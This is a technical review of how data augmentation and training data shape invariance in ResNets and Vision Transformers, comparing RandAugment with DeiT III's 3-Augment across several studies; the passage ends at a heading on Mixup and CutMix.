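The experiments compared a ResNet-18 with 70% top-1 accuracy, a ViT-L/16 with 80%, and an untrained copy of each. They used the embedding just before the classifier and transformed pictures at ten strengths, from 0 (unchanged) to 9 (severe). Standard augmentation in these experiments means only random resized crop and horizontal flip.

Bouchacourt and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without augmentation but did not do the same for a ViT, so they could separate the effect of the data from that of augmentation only in the convolutional network. They downloaded their ViT already trained. Its 80% accuracy is above the 76.5% that Dosovitskiy and colleagues got from ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-1k alone, so it was probably trained on more data or with a heavier recipe.

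| Change to the picture | Effect of training, both networks | Extra effect of crop and flip, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | more invariant | slightly more invariant |
| Zooming in | same on average, with less spread | almost none |
| Colour and tone | more invariant | no clear pattern |
| Rotation and shear | less invariant | no clear pattern |

They conclude that the data is the main source of invariance and that augmentation only adds to it. The zooming result is the most surprising, because random resized crop can enlarge an object's area more than twelvefold, yet training with it made the network hardly more tolerant of enlargement. A separate accuracy test gave a similar result. When they zoomed into the validation pictures, the ResNet-18 trained with crops lost less accuracy than the one trained without, but its accuracy began to fall at the smallest zooms, well within the range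 it had trained on. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since zooming cuts off the edges of the picture.

The architecture had little effect on most of the scores. For shifts, the ViT scored slightly higher than the ResNet-18 both before and after training. Convolutions have translation equivariance built in, but equivariance doesn't imply invariance. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that a shift pushes the embeddings of different pictures in a similar direction in an untrained ResNet-18 but not in an untrained ViT. The ResNet's embedding therefore changes when the picture shifts, but in a predictable way. The untrained ViT probably scores high because its random attention weights are all nearly equal, so the class token receives roughly an average over the patches, and that average hardly depends on the patches' positions.

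### What the random crop does for accuracy

Random resized crop moves an object and enlarges it at the same time. To separate these effects, Bouchacourt and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 150 epochs with only parts of the operation, running each version five times. The standard errors are about 0.1 points.

| Training crop | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed centre crop (no augmentation) | 63.49% |
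| Random zoom into the centre | 67.84% |
| Fixed-size crop at a random position | 67.93% |
| Shift of up to 30%, then fixed centre crop | 69.14% |
| Shift of up to 30%, then random zoom into the centre | 69.30% |
| Random resized crop | 70.05% |

Shifting alone recovers 5.65 of the 6.56 points that the full crop adds, and the paper concludes that translation drives the gain. That conclusion depends on the order in which the parts are added. Zooming alone recovers 4.35 points, about two-thirds of the gain, but adds only 0.16 points once the shifts are in place. This large overlap suggests that much of the benefit of either one comes simply from more varied training images.

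The accuracy results also fit poorly with the idea that crops help by teaching invariance. Crop and flip made ResNet-18 only slightly more invariant to shifts and hardly more invariant to zooming, yet cropping raised accuracy by more than six points.

In another experiment they kept the range of crop areas at 8% to 100% but changed how often each area came up, by drawing it from a Beta(1, β) distribution rescaled to that range. Setting β = 1 gives the usual uniform distribution, and a larger β makes small crops more common. The average areas in the table come from their formula for the mean.

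| β | Average crop area | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 69.32% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 70.17% |
| 1 (default) | 54% | 70.11% |
| 2 | 39% | 69.52% |
| 3 | 31% | 68.79% |
| 10 | 16% | 63.74% |

Accuracy is flat around the default and falls sharply when most crops are tiny. At β = 10, the network does about as well as with no augmentation. Bouchacourt and colleagues describe a trade-off in which small crops make objects look much larger in training than at test time, while crops close to the full picture offer too little variation in size to encourage scale invariance. The size mismatch is a good explanation for the losses at high β. Their explanation for the small loss at β = 0.1 is weaker, because they measured only accuracy in this experiment, and their own scores show that even the default crop barely improves scale invariance. A general lack of variety in the crops would explain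 that loss just as well.

They also tried Augerino, a method that learns the range of its augmentations together with the network's weights. With shifts alone, it learned large ones, up to 50% of the width and about 37% of the height, and reached 67.2%. With both shifts and zooms, it did worse, even though it could have learned not to zoom.

### What the photographs supply

If a network learns invariance from the data, it should become tolerant of the ways photographs of the same class differ. To test this, Bouchacourt and colleagues took two training photographs of the same class, transformed one, and checked whether its embedding moved closer to the other's. For example, if darkening one picture of a wool blanket brings its embedding closer to another's, then brightness is one of the ways pictures of wool differ.

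No single transformation raised the similarity across all classes. The best one for each class raised it by 3.4% on average, and 78% of the top transformations changed colour or tone, while 22% changed geometry. When only geometric transformations were allowed, leaving the picture unchanged was best for 64% of classes. Rotation helped for velvet, wool, handkerchiefs and envelopes, which have no right way up. The transformations to which training had made the networks more invariant were much more likely to rank among a class's top five. Most ImageNet objects appear upright, so a network can use their orientation, which would explain why training lowers invariance to rotation.

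The test is partly circular, because the embeddings come from a ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs. If that network were fully invariant to a transformation, the transformation could not change any similarity and would score zero. Another of their measurements fits the theory badly. They used a segmentation network to find the main object in each training picture, and found that its size varied widely, from 31% to 74% of the frame, while its centre stayed close to the middle. Yet training increased invariance to shifts and left invariance to zooming unchanged. They admit that the role of scale remains unclear.

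### Tiny shifts in 410 networks

Bouchacourt and colleagues studied one convolutional network and one ViT. Gruver and colleagues computed the Lie derivative, which captures the effect of shifts much smaller than a pixel, for 410 pretrained classifiers, including convolutional networks, ViTs and networks that mix patches with fully connected layers. More accurate networks tended to have smaller equivariance errors, and the architectures did not differ significantly at equal accuracy. The same held for small rotations and shears, and for two other measures that shift pictures by up to 10 pixels.

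Splitting the error by layer helps explain why convolutional networks had no advantage. In ViTs, the largest share comes from the first step, which cuts the image into patches, and the rest is spread evenly over the normalisation, attention and per-token layers. In convolutional networks, the error comes mostly from downsampling and nonlinear functions. All of these cause aliasing, which the built-in equivariance of convolutions doesn't prevent.

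Gruver and colleagues also compared ways to reduce the error. Adding a blur filter to ResNet-50's downsampling layers, an architectural fix for aliasing, reduced it, but larger models, larger datasets and better training recipes could reduce it more. A modern training recipe for ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, reduced the error about as much as the blur filter did, even though much of the recipe's accuracy gain comes from Mixup and CutMix, which have no obvious connection to shifts.

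This survey compares finished models that differ in size, data, training recipe and architecture all at once, so it can't show what caused the differences between them. Confidence may also affect the scores. Gruver and colleagues measure the change in class probabilities, which barely move under any small disturbance when a network is very confident, so a network could score well on equivariance partly because it is confident.

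They also found that networks were less equivariant on test pictures than on training pictures, and that the gap grew on medical images of tissue and retinas. The gap was similar for ViTs and convolutional networks. But a ViT can learn an invariance well when the task requires it. A ViT that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures reached 1.14% error on handwritten digits rotated by any angle, after 100 epochs of further training. Networks built to be rotation-equivariant had errors between 0.68% and 2.28%.

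Architecture still matters for exact invariance. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) trained XCiT models on ImageNet for 400 epochs with XCiT's own recipe. XCiT's attention compares channels instead of patches. They then trained versions with every source of aliasing removed or reduced. When they shifted validation pictures by random whole numbers of pixels, wrapping the part that left one side around to the other, the ordinary XCiT-Small kept its prediction for 91.4% of the pictures and the modified one for 99.5%. Accuracy without shifts was almost the same, at 82.0% and 81.8%, so it didn't reveal the sensitivity to shifts that the training recipe had left in the ordinary model. When an adversary picked the worst whole-pixel shift for each picture, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 70.9% and the modified one's only to 81.3%.

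### Inside the network

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, studied the intermediate layers. They took each channel's response to a shifted picture and searched the layer for the channel whose response to the original picture correlated with it most strongly, once that response was shifted by the same amount. They tested four convolutional networks, a ViT and an MLP-Mixer (a patch network without attention), all trained for ImageNet, with diagonal shifts of 1 to 32 pixels.

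The ViT and the Mixer had less translation equivariance than the convolutional networks in the early and middle layers. The ViT also had less equivariance to quarter and half turns than the convolutional networks in its intermediate layers, but it had the most of all six networks after the final pooling. ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3, the two convolutional networks with the most rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers, had the least at the end. Six networks are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that equivariance inside a network doesn't reliably predict how stable the final representation is.

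In the same paper, Bruintjes and colleagues report two other experiments that point in this direction. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with and without random quarter turns, and the turns changed its equivariance only near the end of the network. They also trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. The wider ones had less translation equivariance in the intermediate layers but equal invariance at the output. Lin and colleagues describe a similar difference between layers in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. With depth, its equivariance score falls from about 0.95, while its invariance score rises from 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settle within the first 10 of 200 epochs.

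Augmentation did affect the intermediate layers in one experiment. Bruintjes and colleagues trained ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 with one augmentation at a time, three runs each. Compared with no augmentation, random crops and RandAugment increased translation equivariance from the middle layers onward, CutMix reduced it in the middle layers, and horizontal flips had no significant effect. RandAugment's effect probably comes from the shifts in its standard list of transformations.

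### Large shifts

*Generalization to translation shifts* (Gunasekar, 2022) gives the clearest evidence that augmentation matters for transformers. Gunasekar added a plain border 8 pixels wide around each 32 × 32 CIFAR picture, trained networks with the picture in the middle of the frame, and measured their accuracy with it anywhere in the frame. Because of the border, shifting the picture never cut any of it off. The transformer was CaiT, a deeper variant of the ViT, with 17 million parameters, and all the networks were trained from scratch for 1,600 epochs.

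Without augmentation, the convolutional networks lost about 10% of their accuracy at the worst positions, while CaiT and a fully connected network could lose 30% to 50%. Flips and random shifts of at most 4 pixels made all the networks more robust, and the convolutional networks became almost perfectly robust to shifts of 8 pixels. With the full pipeline, which added RandAugment, random erasing and mixing, CaiT matched ResNet-18 in accuracy and was also robust to 8-pixel shifts. On TinyImageNet, where the images and shifts were larger, CaiT began to lose its robustness, while the convolutional networks kept theirs.

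Gunasekar also removed random crops, shifts and shears from the full pipeline. This reduced pipeline raised CaiT's accuracy on unshifted CIFAR-10 pictures from 77.6% with no augmentation to 95.1%, but did not significantly improve its robustness to shifts. Adding the shifts back raised accuracy to 97.3% and made the model robust. Heavy augmentation therefore made the transformer robust only when it included shifts, although these could be much smaller than the shifts in the test.

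This measures accuracy, not invariance, and Gunasekar points out that a network could pass by learning a separate cat detector for each position.

### Position as a useful cue

A ViT can also use position as evidence. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) estimated how much of a ViT's answer comes from the position vectors and how much from the picture. They scrambled the position vectors or replaced parts of the picture, and attributed the resulting change in the output to whichever they had altered. They trained small ViTs from scratch on several datasets at 32 × 32 pixels, using Mixup, CutMix, random erasing and RandAugment's non-geometric operations.

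EuroSAT's satellite pictures have no natural centre, and a ViT did better on them without position vectors. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the task is to name the middle digit, so removing the position vectors greatly reduced accuracy. Adding augmentations that move or distort the picture made the ViTs rely less on position. With these augmentations, accuracy rose on the datasets where position mattered least and fell where it mattered more, and training almost failed on Oxford-Flowers-102, a small set of flower photographs.

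They then chose settings to suit each dataset. On SVHN, leaving out spatial augmentation and adding a class token raised accuracy from 90.9% to 94.8%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the same settings lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 72.4%. Because they changed more than one setting, the drop can't be attributed to augmentation alone. But Imagenette is the most relevant of these datasets to this report, and its result doesn't support dropping spatial augmentation on ImageNet.

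Bruintjes and van Gemert also tested a pretrained ImageNet ViT-Ti/16, a model smaller than ViT-S. Position vectors accounted for about 20% of its answers, roughly as much as in ViTs trained on Imagenette alone, so training on a hundred times more images had not removed the reliance. Because a ViT also needs position vectors to know which patches are neighbours, a 20% share doesn't mean that the model fails when objects move.

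Position can also remain in the features without affecting the answer. *What DINO saw* (2026) examines DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels, whose patch features carry information about position. A linear classifier trained on these features to label every region of a picture scored 0.762 on the original pictures and 0.760 when they were shifted with wrap-around. This suggests that the classifier had learned to ignore the positional information. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut the score to 0.456.

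### Why the studies seem to disagree about ViTs

| Study | What they measured | Size of shift | Transformers against convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchacourt and colleagues | invariance of the final embedding | ten strengths, up to severe | slightly higher |
| Gruver and colleagues | equivariance error of the class probabilities | less than a pixel | equal at equal accuracy |
| Bruintjes and colleagues | equivariance of intermediate features | 1 to 32 pixels | lower in early and middle layers |
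| Gunasekar | accuracy on shifted pictures | up to a quarter of the picture's width | much lower without augmentation, similar with all of it |

These results are compatible because a ViT's class token can be stable under a shift even if its early layers fail to track the shift, as the rotation results of Bruintjes and colleagues suggest. This difference between the internal layers and the output may also explain why Gruver and colleagues found larger models more equivariant while Bruintjes and colleagues found wider ones less so.

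The size of a shift matters in a way specific to ViTs, because a shift by a whole patch leaves the contents of the patches intact, except at the edges, while a shift by half a patch changes the contents of every patch. A ViT could therefore handle a large shift better than a small one, and a test that uses only one size could overestimate or underestimate its invariance.

The training data differs too. ImageNet photographs show objects in somewhat different places, so the data can teach some tolerance of shifts without augmentation. In Gunasekar's experiments every training picture sat in the middle of its frame, so a transformer trained without augmentation couldn't learn from the data that position doesn't matter. Her result and that of Bouchacourt and colleagues could both be right if augmentation adds a great deal of tolerance when objects are always centred but little when their positions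 already vary.

### Augmentations other than crop and flip

Most of these experiments varied only crops, flips and shifts, so they can't show what RandAugment, 3-Augment or the mixing methods do to a ViT on ImageNet. But Bouchacourt and colleagues found that networks trained with only crop and flip had become more invariant to changes of colour and tone, which neither operation makes. So if a DeiT III model handles grey images well, 3-Augment's greyscale operation may be only part of the reason. A fair test would compare it with a model trained on the same recipe without greyscale.

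An augmentation's description also doesn't tell us what its effect will be. In the similarity test, crop and flip made ResNet-18's embeddings more stable even under transformations that were not used in training. The ResNeXt-50 recipe with Mixup and CutMix lowered the error for tiny shifts, but CutMix alone did not improve ResNet-44's response to shifts on CIFAR-10. Gunasekar's transformer, by contrast, became robust to shifts only when the training images were shifted.

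The data and the augmentation seem most likely to conflict over rotation. Training on ImageNet made both networks less invariant to rotation and shear, while DeiT's RandAugment rotates, shears or shifts almost a third of the training pictures. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* hints that augmentation might have the stronger effect. In two-layer transformers trained on three-dimensional shapes, more rotation augmentation made the attention maps in both layers more invariant to rotation. But a chair in that dataset has the same label at any angle, whereas ImageNet's upright photographs give a network reasons to represent orientation.

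## RandAugment and 3-Augment compared

RandAugment mostly rearranges the information in an image, while two of 3-Augment's three operations usually erase a good deal of it. Inverting an image only rearranges information, because inverting it again restores the original. A ViT could therefore learn to recognise negatives without ignoring anything. Greyscale erases colour, which no layer can recover, so the network has to recognise a grey goldfinch from other features, even if it still uses colour in other images.

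### What each operation removes

The table covers the RandAugment and 3-Augment lists at the strengths in the DeiT and DeiT III recipes. The last column gives the changes that training encourages the network to ignore, though it may not learn to ignore them.

| Operation | List | Destroys | Keeps | Reason to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 3-Augment | hue and saturation | outlines, texture, shading | colour |
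| Gaussian blur | 3-Augment | fine detail | colour, outlines, layout | fine texture |
| Solarise, threshold 128 | 3-Augment | which half of the scale a value came from | detail within bright or dark areas | true hue, order of light and dark |
| Solarise, threshold 26 | RandAugment | the difference between near-black and near-white | almost everything, as a negative | light-on-dark versus dark-on-light |
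| Invert | RandAugment (timm) | nothing | everything, as a negative | light-on-dark versus dark-on-light |
| Solarise-add | RandAugment (timm) | the difference between raised dark tones and mid-tones | the brightest areas | depth of shadow |
| Posterise | RandAugment | gradual shading | large areas of similar tone | shading, subtle colour |
| Colour | RandAugment | little | hue, outlines, texture | vividness |
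| Brightness, contrast | RandAugment | detail that clips to black or white | the order of tones | exposure |
| Autocontrast, equalise | RandAugment | the overall lighting | the order of tones in each channel | exposure, colour cast |
| Sharpness | RandAugment | little | nearly everything | crispness of edges |
| Rotate, shear | RandAugment | parts near the edge | colour, texture | uprightness, exact angles |
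| Shift | RandAugment | about 40% of the picture | the rest, intact | position |

RandAugment and 3-Augment both include solarisation, but their different thresholds produce very different results. A goldfinch might have a yellow body, at red, green and blue values of (250, 210, 40), and a black wing at (20, 20, 20). 3-Augment inverts values of 128 or more, which leaves the wing unchanged and turns the body a very dark teal, (5, 45, 40). The strongest edge in the photograph almost disappears, because values from the two halves of the scale share outputs. RandAugment inverts values of 26 or more, which turns the body a strong blue, (5, 45, 215), that still stands out from the wing. Only values of 25 or less and 230 or more share outputs, so the result is nearly an ordinary negative.

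RandAugment's colour operation is also much milder than greyscale. With a factor of 0.19, it turns the yellow body pale beige, (212, 204, 172). This keeps about a fifth of the saturation, which the ViT's first linear layer could amplify. True greyscale gives (203, 203, 203), which has no colour left to amplify.

For Gaussian blur, the size of the loss depends on the size of the pattern. A blur of radius $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every $p$ pixels by

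$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi^2\sigma^2}{p^2}\right).$$

At its maximum radius of 2, 3-Augment's blur leaves less than 1% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, 29% in those that repeat every 8, and 73% in those that repeat every 16, the width of a patch. This removes the barbs of a feather but preserves the bird's outline and colours. RandAugment has no blur, and its nearest equivalent is the sharpness operation set to 0.19, which blends the image with a lightly smoothed copy and leaves about 63% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 4 pixels.

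Rotation and shear appear only in RandAugment. Rotating a square picture by 27 degrees pushes about 15% of it out of the frame. Shearing by 0.27 turns the right angles of a door into angles of 75 and 105 degrees. Both encourage the network to ignore which way up things are, and nothing in 3-Augment does this. RandAugment's shifts are a less important difference, since random resized crop already moves objects around in both recipes.

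3-Augment applies only one of its three operations to each picture, which gives the network less reason to rely on shape. Grey pictures stay sharp, so the network can still use fine texture, and blurred pictures keep their colours, apart from some jitter. Because no training picture lacks both texture and colour, a network could do well by switching between them, without ever relying on outlines alone.

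The recipes that inspired 3-Augment combine the operations. They come from self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels, typically by rewarding it for giving similar embeddings to several altered views of one picture. Such recipes are still in use. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) describes a ViT recipe that applies greyscale with probability 0.2, blur with probability 0.5 and solarisation with probability 0.2. If the draws are independent, 10% of views are both grey and blurred, and 32% receive none of the three operations. Both figures are zero in 3-Augment. The self-supervised objective also directly rewards agreement between a grey view and a coloured one, whereas DeiT III's loss has no such term.

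### RandAugment's origins in convolutional networks

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) at Google introduced RandAugment as a replacement for AutoAugment that needs less computation. AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning to search for a good policy among an enormous number of combinations. RandAugment takes 14 operations from AutoAugment and reduces the search to two numbers, *n* and *m*. One of the 14 is "identity", which leaves the image unchanged. The timm library's list of 15 omits identity and adds invert and solarise-add, so the version in DeiT, which uses this list, is harsher in this respect than the published one.

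The RandAugment experiments used only convolutional classifiers: Wide-ResNet, Shake-Shake and PyramidNet on the small CIFAR images, and ResNet-50 and two sizes of EfficientNet on ImageNet. RandAugment raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%, the same accuracy as with AutoAugment.

The RandAugment paper also estimates how much each operation in its list contributes to accuracy. It trains a Wide-ResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-10 with random subsets of the list and no other augmentation, then averages the change in accuracy when a given operation is added to a subset.

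| Operation | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Rotate | +1.3 |
| Shear, either direction | +0.9 |
| Shift, either direction | +0.4 |
| Autocontrast, sharpness, identity | +0.1 |
| Colour, contrast, brightness, equalise | 0.0 |
| Solarise | −0.1 |
| Posterise | −0.3 |

Identity gains 0.1 points here, so differences of that size mean very little. The geometric operations, all of which 3-Augment omits, helped this network most, while solarisation, which 3-Augment keeps, did not help. This would count against 3-Augment if the result carried over to ViTs on ImageNet, but there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Flips and crops were switched off, so the geometric operations were the only source of geometric variation. Random resized crop would presumably provide much of the same benefit as the shifts, though rotation and shear have no such substitute.

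Touvron and colleagues object that RandAugment was developed for convolutional networks, and they also suspect that it is overfitted because its designers had so many choices. The second objection applies better to AutoAugment, since RandAugment leaves only two numbers to tune. RandAugment does inherit its list of operations, and the range of strengths for each, from work on convolutional networks.

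*Configuring Data Augmentations to Reduce Variance Shift in Positional Embedding* (2024) similarly conjectures that an automated search run on ViTs would find a different policy, though it still recommends RandAugment. According to the paper, ViTs are sensitive to augmentations that systematically change the statistics of the input. It considers colour jitter acceptable because jitter darkens pictures as often as it brightens them. 3-Augment's solarisation clearly fails this criterion because it leaves no pixel value above 127, but adding it didn't lower accuracy on ImageNet's validation set.

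Touvron and colleagues use solarisation for much the same reason as greyscale. They expect its strong colour noise to make the network robust to changes in colour intensity and so more focused on shape. Blur slightly alters the details. These are intended effects, and the explanation for solarisation is the least convincing, given what a threshold of 128 does to the goldfinch's outline.

### Adding the operations one at a time

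Touvron and colleagues trained ViT-B on ImageNet-1k as they built up the list of augmentations. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the validation set, on the same images with ReaL labels (a later relabelling that accepts several correct answers per image), and on ImageNet-V2.

| Augmentation | Validation | ReaL | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter only | 81.4% | 86.1% | 70.3% |
| + greyscale | 81.0% | 86.0% | 69.7% |
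| + blur | 82.7% | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| + solarisation (3-Augment) | 83.1% | 87.7% | 72.6% |
| 3-Augment without colour jitter | 83.1% | 87.7% | 72.0% |

Greyscale alone lowered accuracy, possibly because of how the operations are applied. Meta's official implementation always applies one operation from a list to each picture, so if the ablation simply shortened the list to greyscale, every training picture was grey. This is an inference, because the published code contains only the final version with three operations.

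The numbers fit quite well with a network that largely ignores colour. When the three colour channels are always identical in training, the first layer learns almost nothing that distinguishes them, and weight decay shrinks whatever colour sensitivity the random initial weights had. At test time, such a network would treat a colour photograph more or less as a grey one, misclassifying the images for which colour is decisive and getting the rest right. Never having seen colour would then account for a loss of roughly 0.4 points, which is surprisingly small.

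If the inference is right, adding blur to the list cuts the share of grey pictures from all of them to half, so the 1.7-point gain combines the benefit of blur with the benefit of getting colour back. Adding solarisation cuts the share to a third. The increments therefore don't measure the separate effects of the three operations. The model in the greyscale row would also be the least sensitive to colour and the least accurate of the five, which would count against the idea that colour invariance is what makes 3-Augment work.

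Alternatively, Touvron and colleagues may have left two-thirds of the pictures in the greyscale row, and a third of those in the blur row, without any of the three operations. The increments would then be much easier to interpret. Testing the trained network on grey copies of the validation pictures would show which happened, because a network trained only on grey pictures should score about the same on the grey and original versions.

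Some of the differences in this table could be noise. Touvron and colleagues put the standard deviation between runs at around 0.1 points for their ViT-B baseline, and at 0.2 points on ImageNet-V2, which has only 10,000 images. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times larger, or about 0.14 and 0.28 points. The gain with blur is much larger than that on all three test sets. The 0.4-point loss with greyscale and the 0.4-point gain with solarisation are both nearly three standard deviations on the validation set, so they are probably real, but the gain from solarisation disappears on ImageNet-V2. Colour jitter makes no difference on the validation set and adds 0.6 points on ImageNet-V2, about two standard deviations.

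### 3-Augment against RandAugment

In the main comparison, Touvron and colleagues trained all the ViTs for 400 epochs with the DeiT III recipe and changed only the augmentation policy.

| Network | Validation, RandAugment | Validation, 3-Augment | Gap | V2, RandAugment | V2, 3-Augment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.7% | 80.4% | −0.3 | 69.3% | 69.7% | +0.4 |
| ViT-B | 82.7% | 83.1% | +0.4 | 72.2% | 72.6% | +0.4 |
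| ViT-L | 84.0% | 84.2% | +0.2 | 73.8% | 74.3% | +0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 79.4% | −0.1 | 67.6% | 67.8% | +0.2 |

Only the ViT-B gap on the validation set is clearly larger than chance would produce. The ViT-L gap is about one and a half standard deviations, the ViT-S gap is about two in the opposite direction, and the ResNet-50 gap is negligible. These estimates assume that the noise measured on ViT-B is typical, but ViT-L may be noisier. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained hundreds of ViT-S/16 models in groups of three seeds. One set of these groups had standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.26 points, which gives some support for the general size of the noise.

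On ImageNet-V2, all three ViTs score higher with 3-Augment than with RandAugment, by about the same amount. No single gap reaches two standard deviations, but the average gain of 0.43 points is more than 2.5 times its standard deviation of 0.16. So 3-Augment probably generalises slightly better than RandAugment for ViTs in this recipe, by less than half a point.

This supports the architectural argument less than it first appears to. If RandAugment suited convolutional networks and 3-Augment suited ViTs, ViT-S should have gained on the validation set. Instead, like ResNet-50, a network of similar size, it did slightly worse. Size could explain the pattern about as well as architecture.

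In the same comparison, AutoAugment reached 82.8% on ViT-B and 84.0% on ViT-L, practically level with RandAugment. TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen operation at a random strength to each picture, reached only 82.3% and 83.6%. It is about as simple as 3-Augment and also changes each picture once, yet it trails 3-Augment by 0.8 and 0.6 points. Simplicity therefore doesn't explain 3-Augment's advantage, which must come from its choice of operations or their strength.

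The switch to 3-Augment also accounts for a fairly small part of DeiT III's improvement. With RandAugment, ordinary cross-entropy and 300 epochs, ViT-B scored 80.9%. Switching to binary cross-entropy added 1.3 points, LayerScale 0.3, another 100 epochs 0.2, and 3-Augment 0.4. These gains depend on the order in which the changes were made, but the loss function seems to have mattered more than the augmentation.

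None of these experiments measured invariance. Greyscale could improve accuracy by making the network ignore colour and attend to shape, but the gain could equally come from blurred, grey and solarised copies being harder to memorise. Touvron and colleagues' statements about colour and shape are therefore hypotheses. A later section covers what networks actually rely on.

### What later recipes did with 3-Augment

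DeiT III has become a standard baseline for plain ViTs. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a systematic update of the architecture, compares its base model's 84.2% with DeiT III's 83.8%. But RandAugment is still common in recipes for training from scratch. *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026) reuses DeiT's augmentations, including its RandAugment settings. *ViT³* (2025) follows the recipe of Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, and so uses RandAugment with Mixup, CutMix and random erasing.

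*ViT³* explains its choice of policy as a way to compare fairly with earlier work, which isn't evidence that either policy is better. There may also be a technical reason, since a recipe adjusted for plain ViTs doesn't necessarily help related architectures. When Touvron and colleagues trained other transformers with the whole DeiT III recipe, Swin-S's accuracy fell from its published 83.0% to 82.1% and Swin-B's from 83.5% to 82.2%, while the plain ViT-B's rose from 81.8% to 83.1%.

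These papers also use the name RandAugment for several different implementations. Chou reimplemented the version in Google's Big Vision code, found that its contrast operation was broken, and fixed it for the experiments. The version in timm also departs from the published one, so models from two papers that report "RandAugment" may have been trained on noticeably different images. This makes a gap of 0.2 points between policies hard to interpret.

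Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) come closest to a re-test in *ForAug*, which proposes cutting objects out of images and pasting them onto new backgrounds. To show that this helps under different conditions, they trained ViTs on ImageNet-1k for 300 epochs with several existing augmentation pipelines, three runs each. The figures below are from the runs without their method.

| Pipeline | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
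|---|---|---|---|
| 3-Augment + CutMix | 79.1% | 77.6% | 75.3% |
| Crop, flip, jitter + Mixup + CutMix | 79.8% | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| RandAugment + Mixup + CutMix | 80.1% | 81.9% | 79.3% |

This appears to reverse the DeiT III result, by a wide margin for ViT-B, but the pipelines differ in much more than the augmentation policy. The 3-Augment pipeline omits Mixup and random erasing, replaces random resized crop with simple random crop, and uses a different optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. These are largely the settings Touvron and colleagues recommend for pretraining on ImageNet-21k. On ImageNet-1k, they found that giving up random resized crop lowered ViT-S accuracy by 0.9 points.

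Touvron and colleagues reached 79.9%, 82.8% and 84.1% for the three model sizes with their own ImageNet-1k recipe and the same 300 epochs. Nauen and colleagues' 3-Augment figures are 0.8, 5.2 and 8.8 points lower. A gap that grows this fast with network size looks like overfitting. The table therefore shows that 3-Augment can't regularise a large ViT on a million images without enough help from the rest of the recipe, but it doesn't show that RandAugment is the better set of augmentations.

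Their comparison of the other two pipelines is cleaner because most of the settings match. Adding RandAugment and random erasing to crop, flip, jitter, Mixup and CutMix raised ViT-B by 3.3 points and ViT-S by 0.3. The ViT-L results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

Nauen and colleagues also came near to measuring an invariance. They pasted a shrunken object into each cell of a 3 × 3 grid and recorded accuracy for each position. They define centre bias as

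$$1 - \frac{\text{average accuracy in the eight outer cells}}{\text{accuracy in the centre cell}},$$

so a network that recognises objects equally well everywhere scores 0.

| Pipeline | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-Augment + CutMix | 22.8% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| RandAugment + Mixup + CutMix | 18.9% | 17.7% | 19.2% |

The networks trained with RandAugment depended less on position at every size. One would expect this from RandAugment, whose operations include shifting images by 40% of their width, but random resized crop could produce the same result by itself, and only the RandAugment pipeline used it. Like Gunasekar's test on shifted images, this measure is based on accuracy, not invariance.

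*Vision-LSTM* (Alkin, Beck and colleagues, 2024) compares DeiT and DeiT III models, as whole recipes, on VTAB-1K, a set of 19 transfer tasks. For ViT-S, the averages were almost the same, at 67.1% for DeiT and 67.2% for DeiT III. DeiT III was better on natural photographs (75.0% against 73.3%) but worse on medical and satellite images (83.2% against 83.8%) and on structured tasks such as counting objects (52.3% against 53.2%). For ViT-B, DeiT III was again better on photographs and slightly worse on medical and satellite images, but it was better on the structured tasks. The recipes differ in too many other ways, and the deficits are too small, to conclude that heavy greyscale and blur made the networks lose some fine colour and texture that medical images need.

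### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published study that trains the same ViT with RandAugment and with 3-Augment, keeps everything else fixed, and measures what each trained network is invariant to. Some studies come close. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) compares ViTs trained with basic augmentations, RandAugment, AugMix (which blends several altered copies of a picture) and a new augmentation based on style transfer, but it predates 3-Augment. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) examines how training affects how local a network's attention is, but the protocols it compares differ in AutoAugment, colour jitter, CutMix and label smoothing, and none of them uses 3-Augment.

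The experiment would not be especially difficult. It would need ViT-B models trained with the DeiT III recipe under RandAugment, under 3-Augment and under colour jitter alone, with a few seeds each. The jitter-only models would show how much invariance to colour and tone models learn from the photographs themselves, the effect that Bouchacourt and colleagues found. A fourth regime, 3-Augment with unaltered images in place of the grey ones, would isolate the effect of greyscale. Rotation would be the most interesting transformation to measure, because RandAugment and the photographs have opposite effects on invariance to it.

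## Mixup and CutMix

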